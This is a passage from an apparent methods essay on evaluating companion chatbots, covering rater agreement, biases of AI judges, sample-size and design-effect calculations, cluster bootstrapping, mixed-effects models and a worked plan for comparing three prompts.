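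This doesn't undermine the overall result, because MASCOT won three-quarters of the judgments and random clicking would have given it about half. But the study gives no evidence that MASCOT did better in some conversations than in others. The six comparisons that it lost twice may have been due to chance, so a developer who read them might not learn anything about its weaknesses.

A kappa of zero also doesn't show that the raters were indifferent or erratic. Perhaps everyone leaned towards MASCOT but wavered from one comparison to the next, or perhaps about three-quarters of the raters always liked its style and the rest never did. Both would produce roughly the same counts, but each person's ten judgments would show which was more likely. In the first case, most people would have chosen MASCOT between six and nine times, while in the second, about 15 people would have chosen it every time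 and about five never.

One hundred comparisons are also too few to measure kappa precisely. The true value could be around 0.2, which would mean the raters agreed somewhat on which conversations suited MASCOT.

The raters also scored the conversations from 1 to 5 on three qualities that MASCOT's developers hadn't used in training. Each comparison had a first and a second rater, and the paper reports the two sets of scores separately. For helpfulness, MASCOT averaged 4.14 to its rival's 3.58 in the first set, but 4.28 to its rival's 4.36 in the second. With about 50 scores per system in each set, some of the difference between the sets is chance, but a study with only the first set of raters would have reported a clear gain in helpfulness that didn't appear in the second. MASCOT scored higher in both sets for emotional appropriateness and perceived safety, though only one of those four differences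 was statistically significant.

### Agreement under different designs

Other recent studies also found fairly low agreement, but the figures depend heavily on what raters were asked to judge. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, raters compared simulated hotel and restaurant bookings. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, had three experts in Islamic thought compare answers from models with and without training on material their teams had prepared. *FATE-5* (Cho, Kim and Cheong, 2026) tested ways to give a chatbot a personality. Crowd workers read a dialogue between two chatbots, picked the one that showed more of a trait such as talkativeness, and rated how natural the dialogue was.

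| Study | Raters and material | Possible answers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MASCOT*, second study | 2 raters for each of 100 comparisons | A or B | 63% raw, kappa about 0 |
| Persona study, all judgments | 2 raters for each of 175 pairs | A, B or about the same | 47.4% raw, kappa 0.189 |
| Persona study, ties removed | The pairs in which both raters chose a side | A or B | 65.1% raw, kappa 0.304 |
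| Sencar and colleagues | 3 experts, 150 questions, 3 comparisons between models | A, B, tie or both fail | Fleiss' kappa 0.142 |
| Cho and colleagues, trait | About 20 raters for each of 50 dialogues | Speaker A, speaker B or don't know | Alpha 0.49 |
| Cho and colleagues, naturalness | The same raters and dialogues | 1 to 5 | Alpha 0.45 |

In the persona study, removing ties raised raw agreement by almost 18 percentage points, mostly because it left fewer possible answers. The kappas imply that raters would agree by chance about 35% of the time with three answers and 50% with two. Kappa still rose, from 0.189 to 0.304, perhaps because the pairs in which both raters had a preference were easier to judge.

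Preference tests should not be expected to reach the highest agreement figures, which come from *FATE-5*. The researchers had assigned one speaker a higher level of the trait than the other, so the question had a correct answer. Judging which speaker is more talkative also depends less on personal taste than choosing which one you would rather confide in. The agreement figure of 0.139 that *CounselPlex* reports is probably more typical for companion dialogue.

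Agreement also falls when the two systems are similar. The three experts in the study by Sencar and colleagues had a kappa of 0.183 when they compared the original model with one trained on their teams' example answers. When they compared that trained model with a version that had also learned from their preferences, kappa was only 0.036. Both comparisons used the same experts, questions and instructions, but the two trained models were harder to tell apart, and the experts chose a tie in 36% of judgments, up from 20% in the first comparison.

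The experts had low agreement on individual answers but reached the same overall verdict. The table shows how each expert judged the model trained on example answers against the original.

| | Trained model better | Original better | Tie | Both fail | Trained model's share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 35.3% | 7.3% | 25.3% | 32.0% | 83% |
| Second expert | 58.0% | 14.0% | 22.0% | 6.0% | 81% |
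| Third expert | 60.7% | 22.0% | 12.0% | 5.3% | 73% |

All three experts clearly favoured the trained model. Much of the disagreement came from the first expert, who rejected both answers about five times as often as the others. If one expert chose "both fail" and another chose "trained model better", a kappa calculated over four options counts this as a full disagreement, even if the stricter expert also thought the trained model's answer was less bad.

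### Why many raters can give a steady score

Individual raters in *FATE-5* often disagreed, but averages over about twenty of them were very stable. Cho and colleagues measured this stability with split-half reliability. They divided each dialogue's raters into two groups, averaged each group's ratings, and correlated the two sets of averages across dialogues. They then adjusted the result upwards, because each average used only half of the raters. The reliability was 0.94 for naturalness and 0.90 for the trait question.

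Averaging works because the quirks of individual raters tend to cancel out. One person marks a dialogue down for a joke that another enjoys, while anything that most readers notice, such as garbled sentences, pulls every rating the same way. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how quickly the average improves. If a single rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has a reliability of:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

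If we use alpha as an estimate of r, twenty raters with an r of 0.45 should have a reliability of 0.94. Cho and colleagues found the same reliability for naturalness. The next table compares this with an r of 0.14, which is close to the experts' kappa. The formula was designed for scores, so the second row is only a rough guide for choices.

| Reliability of one rater | 5 raters | 10 raters | 20 raters |
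|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

If r is zero, as MASCOT's counts suggest, the formula gives zero for any number of raters. Adding raters would then not help identify which conversations were better. It would still make the overall win rate more precise, because that rate is averaged over conversations as well as people. This averaging also explains why people who read conversations with the four empathetic chatbots barely agreed on single conversations, yet their average rating for each chatbot closely matched the users' own.

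The dialogues in *FATE-5* also varied widely in quality. Average human ratings for naturalness, on a scale from 0 to 100, ranged from 20 to 74 across methods. Raters agree more easily when some of the material is plainly bad, so twenty raters comparing two polished companions would probably produce a less reliable score for each conversation.

A stable average can also hide lasting disagreement. If 60% of people prefer flattery and 40% prefer candour, a larger sample will measure that split more precisely, but the two groups will still disagree. A developer who relies on the average and builds only a flattering companion would leave many users dissatisfied.

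### Carelessness, unclear questions and taste

Raters may disagree because some are careless, because they understand the question differently, or because they like different things. Researchers need to respond differently to each cause.

Careless raters miss obvious winners and contradict themselves on swapped pairs. Attention checks like ACUTE-Eval's can identify them, but only if no sensible person would dispute which reply is better. Using the candid lunch reply as the correct answer in a check would remove raters who like flattery, making it look as though nearly everyone prefers candour. Shorter sessions can also help. *MASCOT* limited each person to ten comparisons to avoid fatigue.

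When the question is unclear, careful raters can answer consistently and still disagree, because one is judging warmth and the other advice. Their written reasons often show this. Researchers can reword the question, ask about each quality separately, or train raters with examples. But training has limits. The experts in the study by Sencar and colleagues had helped define a good answer and had six criteria ranked by priority, yet their agreement was low.

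Training can also make raters agree more than users do. If researchers teach raters that a good companion never takes sides, the raters will probably agree more often and the flattering reply will lose. That training is appropriate for checking whether a reply follows a guideline, but it spoils a test of what ordinary users prefer. Raters in a test of user preferences should practise using the buttons without learning which reply to pick.

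Researchers should add raters when people share a taste but each judgment is noisy, and report groups separately when tastes differ. They can define groups in advance, for instance by age or by experience with companion chatbots, or look for people whose choices follow the same pattern across many pairs. Groups found in the data need a second test with new raters, since random variation also produces apparent patterns. Showing raters the same pair again in swapped order also helps distinguish taste from noise, because a rater with an unusual but real taste will make the same choice both times. This check wasn't possible in *FATE-5*, since no worker judged the same dialogue twice.

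An earlier study suggests that pairwise tests may be especially sensitive to who does the judging. *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2023) compared how four groups of evaluators assessed the same four chatbots. Scores on a rating scale changed little between groups, but pairwise choices varied more. Evaluators with different levels of chatbot expertise also differed on some questions. The chatbots were much weaker than current ones, so the size of these effects may have changed. If a team replaces students with experienced companion users halfway through a test, the two sets of results may not be safe to combine.

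### AI judges as an extra rater

An AI judge can compare thousands of pairs in the time a person needs for ten. Researchers test whether its choices resemble people's by having both judge the same pairs. A fair baseline for its agreement with people is how often people agree with each other, because a judge can't agree with both people when they choose different responses.

By that standard, the AI judges in the persona study, Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini, did well. They judged the same 175 pairs as the human raters.

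| | Agreement with ties | Kappa | Agreement without ties | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human raters | 47.4% | 0.189 | 65.1% | 0.304 |
| A human rater and an AI judge | 59.0% | 0.337 | 76.3% | 0.525 |

The AI judges agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other. A consistent judge would produce this result if individual human raters were less consistent. Suppose each pair has an answer that most people would give on reflection, and each human rater gives it 77.5% of the time. Two such raters would agree on about 65% of pairs. A judge who always gave the majority's answer would agree with each rater 77.5% of the time, slightly above the 76.3% that the AI judges achieved. The two AI judges agreed with each other on 74% of pairs, and on those pairs they matched the human raters in 83.2% of judgments without ties.

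The AI judges were probably good at predicting what a typical reader would say about a booking. But the human raters were themselves predicting what would satisfy a simulated user, so the result doesn't show that an AI judge can tell how a lonely person feels after a conversation.

The judges agreed less well when they scored dialogues one at a time. When rating how well systems adapted to the user's personality, Gemma 4 gave the unadapted systems an average of 1.38 out of 5, while GPT-5-mini gave them 3.06. Their scores for the same combinations of system, task and personality correlated at only 0.15. But the judges' scores showed similar improvements for each personality after the system learned the user's personality, with a correlation of 0.92. AI judges, like people, can score consistently high or low, and comparing scores from the same judge removes much of that difference.

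### When AI judges agree with each other but not with people

Zhou, Guan and Zhang (2026) found in *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* that AI judges agreed much more closely with one another than with people. They gave chatbots different styles from attachment theory, which describes how people behave in close relationships. A secure partner is comfortable with closeness, a preoccupied one craves it and fears rejection, a dismissing one keeps a distance, and a fearful one fears rejection and avoids closeness. The chatbots talked to other chatbots as friends or as a couple. Four students and two AI judges scored 192 of these conversations from 1 to 5, and the researchers ranked six chatbots by each judge's average scores.

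| Chatbot | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 | Student 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted as secure | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, prompted as preoccupied | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, prompted as dismissing | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted as fearful | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

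Zhou and colleagues measure agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical. It was 0.971 for the two AI judges and 0.579 for the four students. These figures aren't directly comparable, because W depends on the number of judges. Random rankings give an average W of 0.5 for two judges and 0.25 for four. Converting W to the average correlation between two judges' rankings gives 0.94 for the AI judges and 0.44 for the students, so the AI judges did agree with each other more than the students did. The correlation between each AI judge's ranking and the students' average ranks was 0.545.

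Although the students' overall agreement was moderate, Students 2, 3 and 4 ranked the chatbots in much the same way, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.89. Student 1's ranking had almost no correlation with theirs but correlated strongly with those of Claude (0.89) and GPT-5 (0.94). Student 1 and both AI judges put the preoccupied DeepSeek first, while the other three students put it fourth or fifth.

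With six chatbots and four students, this could be due to chance, especially as some of the average scores were very close. But a single agreement figure still isn't enough, because "moderate agreement" suggests four people with slightly different opinions, while in the table one student seems to score much as the AI judges do and the other three don't. The two AI judges agree so closely that using both provides little more information than using one. They may have learned similar habits from similar training data, including a tendency to give high scores to the intense support that a preoccupied partner gives. In conversations where the preoccupied DeepSeek was the supporter, the AI judges gave its support an average of 4.77, while the students gave it 3.59.

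Five of the six judges ranked the dismissing chatbot last, and Student 2 ranked it fifth. AI judges and people tend to agree about a companion that is plainly cold. They disagree more about which of several warm companions is best, which is usually what a developer wants to know.

### Large and small differences

*Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) measured how agreement changes as the difference between two conversations grows. In the main experiment, people practised comforting an AI that played someone in trouble, such as a person who had just lost a job. An AI judge scored each conversation from -12 to 12, adding points for three helpful habits, such as validating feelings, and subtracting them for three unhelpful ones, such as giving unsolicited advice.

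In a follow-up experiment, 150 new raters each compared ten pairs of these conversations and chose the one in each pair that would make someone sharing a trouble feel more heard. They chose the conversation the AI judge had scored higher 51% of the time when the scores differed by one point, which is about chance, 73% when they differed by five points, and 93% when they differed by ten. A curve fitted to all 1,500 choices gives lower figures for the larger gaps, 65% at five points and 79% at ten, so the 93% may depend on a small number of pairs.

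The researchers therefore could not use a one-point difference in the AI judge's score to predict which conversation a person would choose. A team that used such a judge to compare two similar prompts might find a small, statistically significant lead that no user would notice. A team could also make an AI judge look very accurate by testing it on pairs with an obvious winner. Anyone who reports how often an AI judge agrees with people should also report how much the conversations in each pair differed.

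Kumar and colleagues also had an AI judge make tens of thousands of direct comparisons between conversations, and ranked the conversations from the results. This ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking from people's choices, compared with 0.75 for the ranking from the AI judge's scores. The pairwise format seems to have brought the AI judge closer to the human raters, although it also used many more judgments.

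AI ratings can correlate strongly with human ratings and still get the best method wrong. In *FATE-5*, average human and AI ratings of naturalness had a correlation of 0.84 across 50 dialogues. But when methods were compared on the same base model, the AI judges rated the researchers' own method the most natural, at 43.0 against 39.4 for simple prompting, while people preferred simple prompting, at 74.4 against 67.8. The AI judges rated a larger set of dialogues, which may account for part of the reversal. The correlation was high largely because people and AI judges agreed that the worst methods were much worse, so it would have been little help to a developer choosing between the top two.

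### Biases in AI comparisons

Random errors make an AI judge less sensitive, but errors that favour one side can produce a false winner. Suppose most raters prefer the flattering reply in half of a large set of pairs and the candid reply in the other half, and an AI judge agrees with the majority on 80% of the pairs. If its errors are random, flattering replies win about 50% of the time. If all its errors favour flattering replies, they win 70%. The agreement rate is 80% in both cases, so researchers also need to check which system benefits when the judge and the human raters disagree.

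The order in which answers appear is one well-documented source of such errors. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had AI judges compare pairs of similar answers, then swapped the order and asked again. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65% of pairs and favoured whichever answer came first for 30%. An early version of Claude favoured the first answer for 75%. Newer models may do better, but the test is easy to run on any judge. Because randomising the order still leaves individual verdicts unreliable, researchers can ask for both orders and count a win only when the two verdicts match.

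Repeating the same request is a weaker test for a model than for a person, because a model with its randomness set to zero will usually repeat its answer whether or not the answer was well founded. Changing the wording of the instructions is a stronger test. *MASCOT* reports one in which GPT-4o chose the best of three systems under four altered prompts. The MASCOT system won under all four, but its share of wins ranged from 79.4% to 90.7%. The judge's scores for individual conversations had an average correlation of 0.72 with its original scores.

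AI judges are also more decisive than people. In the persona study, human raters called a tie in 22% of judgments, while Gemma 4 did so in 0.6% of pairs and GPT-5-mini in 7.4%. MASCOT's three AI judges rated their own confidence at 4.79 to 4.88 out of 5 on average. All three made the same choice in 87.2% of conversations, and each picked MASCOT about 90% of the time. When people compared MASCOT with few-shot chain of thought, they picked MASCOT in 69% to 75.5% of judgments. The AI judges chose among three systems in a different set of conversations, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But a developer who saw only the AI result would probably expect users to agree far more than they do.

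A judge may also favour a system trained on the judge's own output. GPT-4o's scores had helped to train MASCOT, so the developers repeated the evaluation with Gemma 3 and Phi-4. GPT-4o gave MASCOT the largest lead over its closest rival on the qualities of individual replies (10.8 points, against 5.9 and 8.1 from the other judges), but the smallest on how well the agents worked together (5.1 points, against 13.4 and 11.1). Its scores had shaped the training for both aspects, so the results show no consistent favouritism, although the choice of judge can halve or double a lead.

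Length can mislead people as well as AI judges. In the study by Sencar and colleagues, the trained model's answers averaged 340 words and the original model's averaged 152, and the experts were more likely to prefer the trained model when its answer was much longer. Their instructions called for complete answers, so some of that preference was probably justified. An AI judge that agrees with people may have learned this bias from them, and comparing its choices with theirs wouldn't reveal it.

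A practical test could use two AI judges from different developers, show them every pair in both orders, and have several people judge a random sample of the same pairs. The human sample should include plenty of close pairs, since AI judges are least reliable on those. Recent judges still need this check, because the two that compared the Reconsider prompt with basic rules disagreed about which was better for GPT.

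## How many judgments a result needs

If a companion prompt wins 30 of 50 judgments, it has won 60% of them. Two equally good prompts would split at least that unevenly about one time in five. With 200 judgments, they would split 60% to 40% or more unevenly only about 0.6% of the time. Researchers can calculate in advance how many judgments they need, but the usual formula assumes that the judgments are independent, which is seldom true in preference tests.

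### The basic calculation

Researchers start by choosing a significance level, usually 5%, which is the chance of declaring a winner when the prompts are equally good. They also choose the power, usually 80%, which is the chance of detecting a real lead of a given size. The last choice is the smallest win rate worth detecting. The formula comes from NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook. For a preference test it becomes:

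n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

Here p is the true win rate, 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% test, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. For a win rate of 60%, the numerator is 0.980 + 0.412. Dividing it by 0.1 gives 13.92, and squaring that gives 194 decisive votes, meaning votes with a winner. If 15% of votes are ties, researchers have to divide 194 by 0.85 to get the total number of votes they need.

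| True win rate | Decisive votes needed | Total votes with 15% ties |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 56 |
| 65% | 85 | 100 |
| 60% | 194 | 229 |
| 55% | 783 | 922 |

Halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of votes needed. NIST also gives a small correction that would add 10 votes at 60% and 20 at 55%.

Close contests also produce more ties. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* reports a median tie rate of 11.4% among frequently compared pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, but 21.1% among those where neither model won more than 60% of decisive votes. With 21.1% ties, detecting a 55% win rate takes about 993 votes. Removing the tie button doesn't reduce the number of votes needed. If 15% of voters have no preference and choose at random, a 60% win rate shrinks to 58.5%, and the test needs 270 votes instead of 229.

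The same paper suggests running a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive votes and using the result to set the size of the full study. In its example, one of two models on Chatbot Arena wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, which implies that the full study needs about 731 votes for 90% power. But with only 50 votes, the 95% interval for the win rate runs from about 42% to 70%, so the true lead could be large enough to detect with 66 votes, or there could be no lead at all. It is safer to size the study for the smallest lead that would change the developer's decision.

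### Why votes are not independent

When five raters judge the same reply, as in *CounselPlex*, one unusually good reply can win all five votes. One person's taste can also count many times if that person judges many pairs. Judgments overlap in the same way when several dialogues are drawn from one situation. For example, if candour suits someone who was left out of lunch, candid replies will probably win in every dialogue about that lunch.

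Reusing conversations can hide how few a test contains. In their tests of whole conversations, Smith and colleagues let each conversation with one chatbot be paired once with each conversation with the other, so 15 conversations per chatbot allow 225 different pairings. They warn that the result then depends on a handful of conversations that may not be typical.

The design effect measures the cost. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, gives the standard formula, which comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

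design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of votes in each group and ρ (rho) is the correlation between two votes in the same group. With five raters per pair and a ρ of 0.14, about the level of agreement in *CounselPlex*, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.14, or 1.56. The required number of decisive votes rises from 194 to 303, which means collecting 357 votes in total if 15% are ties.

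Agreement between raters makes a study less efficient. If raters always agreed, ρ would be 1, and the second rater's vote on a pair would add nothing to the first.

Votes by the same rater also form groups, and when every rater judges a different mix of pairs, the two effects roughly add up. The test of MASCOT's lead treated 200 votes from 20 people as independent. If two votes by the same person had a correlation of 0.1, they would be worth about 105 independent votes. MASCOT's lead would still be statistically significant, but a 57% win rate would not.

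Even a tiny correlation matters in a large group. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) estimated a correlation of 0.0002 between questions in the same subject when comparing two models on a knowledge test. Because each subject had about 860 questions, this raised the number of questions needed by 19%.

Studies of real data show that ignoring groups of related data can change a verdict. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports the uncertainty of models' scores on three question-answering tests. Allowing for related questions made the margin of error 1.1 times as large on one test and 3 times as large on another. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) examines repeated raters, using simulated comparisons based on 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had all rated for safety.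 With 5,000 ratings, one comparison had a p-value of 0.019 when the simulation treated the raters of each conversation as new people, and 0.045 when it tracked which ratings came from the same person.

By contrast, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found that repeated prompts did almost no harm on Chatbot Arena, because visitors write their own prompts and nearly every vote on a pair of models involves a new one. The check didn't cover visitors who vote many times.

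### More situations or more raters

The table shows what 300 decisive votes are worth when ρ is 0.14 and the researchers divide them up in different ways.

| Raters per pair | Pairs of replies | Design effect | Equivalent independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 1.00 | 300 |
| 3 | 100 | 1.28 | 234 |
| 5 | 60 | 1.56 | 192 |
| 10 | 30 | 2.26 | 133 |
| 30 | 10 | 5.06 | 59 |

If each pair comes from a different situation, spreading the votes over more situations is always more efficient. Ten situations could never give more information than about 71 independent votes, however many people judged them. Adding raters would only measure more precisely which prompt wins in those ten situations.

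Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusion for machine translation in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. They simulated many small studies from nearly 140,000 ratings by professional translators and checked how often a repeat study would give the same ranking. For a fixed number of ratings, they recommend rating as many items as possible once each. They also recommend that the same rater see every system's output for a given text, and that raters share the work equally.

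*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item could be the best use of a fixed budget. That finding applies to tests of how closely a model's outputs match the spread of human opinion on each item, which a single rating can't show. A developer who only wants to know which prompt wins more often doesn't need to measure that spread.

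A developer who wants a reliable verdict on each situation needs many raters. *PainterBench* (2026), a test in which people rate drawings made by language models, rearranges the Spearman-Brown formula to give the number of raters needed. For a reliability of 0.75, that number is 3 × (1 − ρ) / ρ, or 19 per situation when ρ is 0.14.

Adding raters per pair can also save time, since a live conversation may take half an hour to collect but five minutes to judge. With 150 pairs, adding a second rater to each gives the equivalent of about 263 independent votes instead of 150, without any new conversations. Two raters per pair also let researchers measure agreement, which is impossible with one.

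### Resampling whole groups

The simplest way to account for several judgments coming from the same person is to treat each person as one result, as *CounselPlex* does. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) does this in its power calculation for a study in which 34 people each made several choices between a personalised reply and another one. With this method, 34 people are enough to detect a win rate of about 74%, but detecting the observed rate of 62% would take about 134 people. The paper sensibly calls its result descriptive. The method is cautious because ten choices by one person contain more information than one choice.

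A cluster bootstrap uses all the votes. It imitates repeating the study with new situations by drawing from the ones already collected. For a test with 120 situations, the steps are:

1. Draw 120 situations at random from the 120, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will appear two or three times and others not at all.
2. Keep every vote on each situation drawn, and count the votes twice if the situation came up twice.
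3. Calculate the win rate from these votes.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the win rates. The middle 95% form the confidence interval.

If the interval excludes 50%, the lead is significant at the 5% level. Cho and colleagues resampled whole dialogues in this way for *FATE-5*.

Drawing only the situations at random accounts for chance in which situations were tested, but not in which raters judged them. To account for both, researchers can also draw raters at random in each round, then weight each vote by the number of times its situation was drawn multiplied by the number of times its rater was drawn. A vote counts six times if its situation was drawn twice and its rater three times, and is left out if either wasn't drawn. This method gives intervals that are slightly too wide, which is safer than having them too narrow.

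The cluster bootstrap needs many groups. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 for a related method, and says that with 11 to 20 groups, a test with a nominal false positive rate of 5% has an actual rate of 8% to 12%. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had only 20 test items, so the verdict on one of its effects depended on the method of analysis. The p-value was 0.025 in the ordinary analysis and 0.18 in the cluster bootstrap, because a few of the resamples contained hardly any of the rare outcome under study.

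### A mixed-effects model

A mixed-effects model estimates the average lead and the variation between raters and situations together. For two prompts, A and B, it can take this form:

log-odds that A wins = average lead + rater's leaning + situation's leaning + position effect

To fit the model, researchers code each decisive vote as 1 if A won and 0 if B won, and record whether A was on the left. They also label each vote with its rater and situation. The software then estimates the average lead and the position effect as single numbers. It treats the raters' leanings as draws from a bell curve centered on zero and estimates the curve's width, rather than estimating each leaning separately. It does the same for situations. If the test includes several replies per situation, the model needs another term for each pair of replies.

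The prompt's lead is significant if the confidence interval for the average lead excludes zero. A wide curve for raters means people's tastes differ, so the developer might offer users a choice of companion styles. A wide curve for situations means each prompt suits different moments.

The average lead describes a typical rater in a typical situation, so it differs slightly from the overall win rate. A lead of 0.5 converts to a 62% chance of winning, but if leanings vary across raters and situations with a standard deviation of 2, the overall win rate is only about 58%. Researchers should report the overall rate, since readers will assume that's what any percentage means.

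With few votes, software can have trouble estimating the widths. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that the standard intervals also fail on small grouped samples, and it suggests a Bayesian model that includes the groups.

### Three or more prompts

Comparing every pair of k prompts takes k × (k − 1) / 2 comparisons, which is 3 for three prompts, 10 for five and 45 for ten. A team that only wants to know whether any new prompt beats the current one can compare each new prompt with the current one and skip the other pairs.

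Every extra test adds another chance of a false positive. If three prompts are equally good and the three tests comparing them are independent, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is about 14%. With ten comparisons it is 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of three comparisons needs a p-value below 0.0167. Detecting a 60% win rate then takes 259 decisive votes per comparison instead of 194.

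Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni and detects more real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the largest with 0.05, and stops at the first failure. If the p-values are 0.012, 0.021 and 0.040, all three comparisons pass, whereas only the 0.012 passes Bonferroni. Each question about each pair of prompts is a separate test, so if raters judge three pairs on warmth, trust and overall preference, the study has nine tests, unless the researchers name one question in advance as the main one.

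To rank prompts, researchers can fit Bradley-Terry strengths to all the votes. The cluster bootstrap still works if they refit the strengths in every round, and the share of rounds in which a prompt comes first shows how secure its place is. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) did this for four models that proposed research ideas in 200 contexts, with six comparisons in each context. Resampling whole contexts made the confidence intervals 11% to 27% wider than resampling single comparisons, but the ranking was the same in all 10,000 rounds.

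No simple formula gives the number of votes needed to rank many systems, so researchers can simulate the whole study at different sizes. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) did so for 24 systems and estimated that a study with 80 people making 30 choices each would have at least a 90% chance of recovering the ranking. That averages fewer than nine votes for each of the 276 possible pairs, which is far too few to settle any one pair on its own.

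### When preferences go in a circle

With three prompts, A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A, even if every rater is consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank the prompts A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two-thirds of raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

A circle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, can also happen by luck. If three prompts are equally good and different people vote on each comparison, a quarter of all studies will show a circle, because two of the eight possible combinations of winners are circular. The size of the leads helps show whether the circle is more than luck. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A must add up to zero. If each of those win rates is 55% from 200 independent votes, the log-odds add up to 0.60 with a standard error of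 0.25. Chance would produce a sum that far from zero less than 2% of the time, so the circle is significant even though none of the three leads is. If the votes are grouped rather than independent, the same sum needs to be bootstrapped.

If the three prompts really do beat each other in a circle, a single ranking is misleading, because the fitted strengths will be nearly equal and a reader will conclude that raters can't tell the prompts apart. The researchers should publish the three head-to-head results and look for groups of raters or types of situation that favour different prompts. The developer can then let users choose a prompt, or pick one on other grounds such as cost.

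### Choosing pairs as the votes come in

Adaptive pairing reduces the number of votes needed by collecting few on pairs where one model is clearly stronger. Petrova and colleagues had 28 models, which make 378 possible pairs. Their algorithm tracked each model's estimated skill and the uncertainty of that estimate, then chose the pairs whose outcome was hardest to predict. They ran it separately in each of 22 demographic groups.

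Pairing models with close rivals saves judgments but makes raw win rates hard to compare. A strong model that mostly meets its closest rival may win 52% of its votes, while a mediocre one wins 60% against weak opponents. The ranking therefore relies on the fitted model, whose assumptions would fail if preferences really formed a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Raters also see more close pairs, so they call more ties. The pairs change as the study runs, so if raters recruited in the second week differ from those in the first, the effect of the raters is mixed up with the effect of the pairs they judged.

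Researchers running adaptive studies may also be tempted to stop as soon as a leader appears. Testing at the 5% level after each of five equal batches raises the chance of a false positive to about 14%. The team should fix the number of votes in advance or use a stricter threshold designed for repeated testing.

Choosing situations adaptively seems to help less. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* tested using some votes to find the prompts that best separated two models, then collecting the remaining votes on those prompts. This didn't help on Chatbot Arena, and on MT-Bench, a fixed set of questions, it raised average power only from 6.7% to 8.1%. It would also change what the win rate measures, because the chosen situations would no longer be typical of what users write.

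### A plan for three companion prompts

Suppose a team is comparing a plain instruction, a persona and a reasoning prompt on the same model. With only three prompts, adaptive pairing wouldn't save many votes, so the team collects the same number for each pair. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a 60% win rate in each comparison, after correcting for three tests.

| Item | Count |
|---|---|
| Situations | 120 |
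| Replies | 720 (2 from each prompt in each situation) |
| Pairs of replies | 720 (240 for each comparison) |
| Raters | 120, each judging 12 pairs from different situations |
| Votes | 1,440 (2 for each pair of replies, 480 for each comparison) |

In each comparison, every situation receives four votes and every rater casts four. The team assumes a correlation of 0.14 between votes on the same situation and 0.05 between votes by the same rater, which gives a design effect of 1 + 3 × 0.14 + 3 × 0.05, or 1.57. This raises the number of decisive votes needed from 259 to 407. Allowing for 15% ties brings the total to 479, just under the 480 planned.

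The correlation of 0.05 is a guess, so the team should run a pilot on separate situations to check both correlations and the tie rate. If the correlation within raters is really 0.10, each comparison needs 525 votes. The team should also recruit about a dozen spare raters to replace any who fail the attention checks. It should collect all three comparisons over the same days, because Smith and colleagues found that crowdworkers' scores for single chatbots varied a good deal from day to day.

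Before collecting votes, the team writes down the main question, how it will treat ties and how it will analyze the results. It will bootstrap situations and raters together, apply Holm's method to the three comparisons, and then estimate each chatbot's strength and check whether the preferences form a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. At a minute per pair, the voting takes 24 hours of paid work. Detecting a 55% win rate with the same design would take about 1,930 votes per comparison, four times as many.

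With 480 votes, each win rate will have a margin of error of about 6 points before the correction for three tests. If the reasoning prompt beats the plain one 55% to 45%, its interval runs from 49% to 61%. That range includes both 50% and 60%, so the team can't conclude either that reasoning helps or that the prompts are equally good. To call them equal for practical purposes, the team would have to decide beforehand which win rates are close enough to 50%, such as 45% to 55%, and collect enough votes for the whole interval to fit inside that range.

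## Whether the preferred companion is the more trustworthy one

A preference test with enough votes can show which of two companions people would rather talk to, but not which one they trust, so researchers have to ask about trust separately. Raters also can't always tell which companion deserves their trust, because that often depends on facts outside the conversation.

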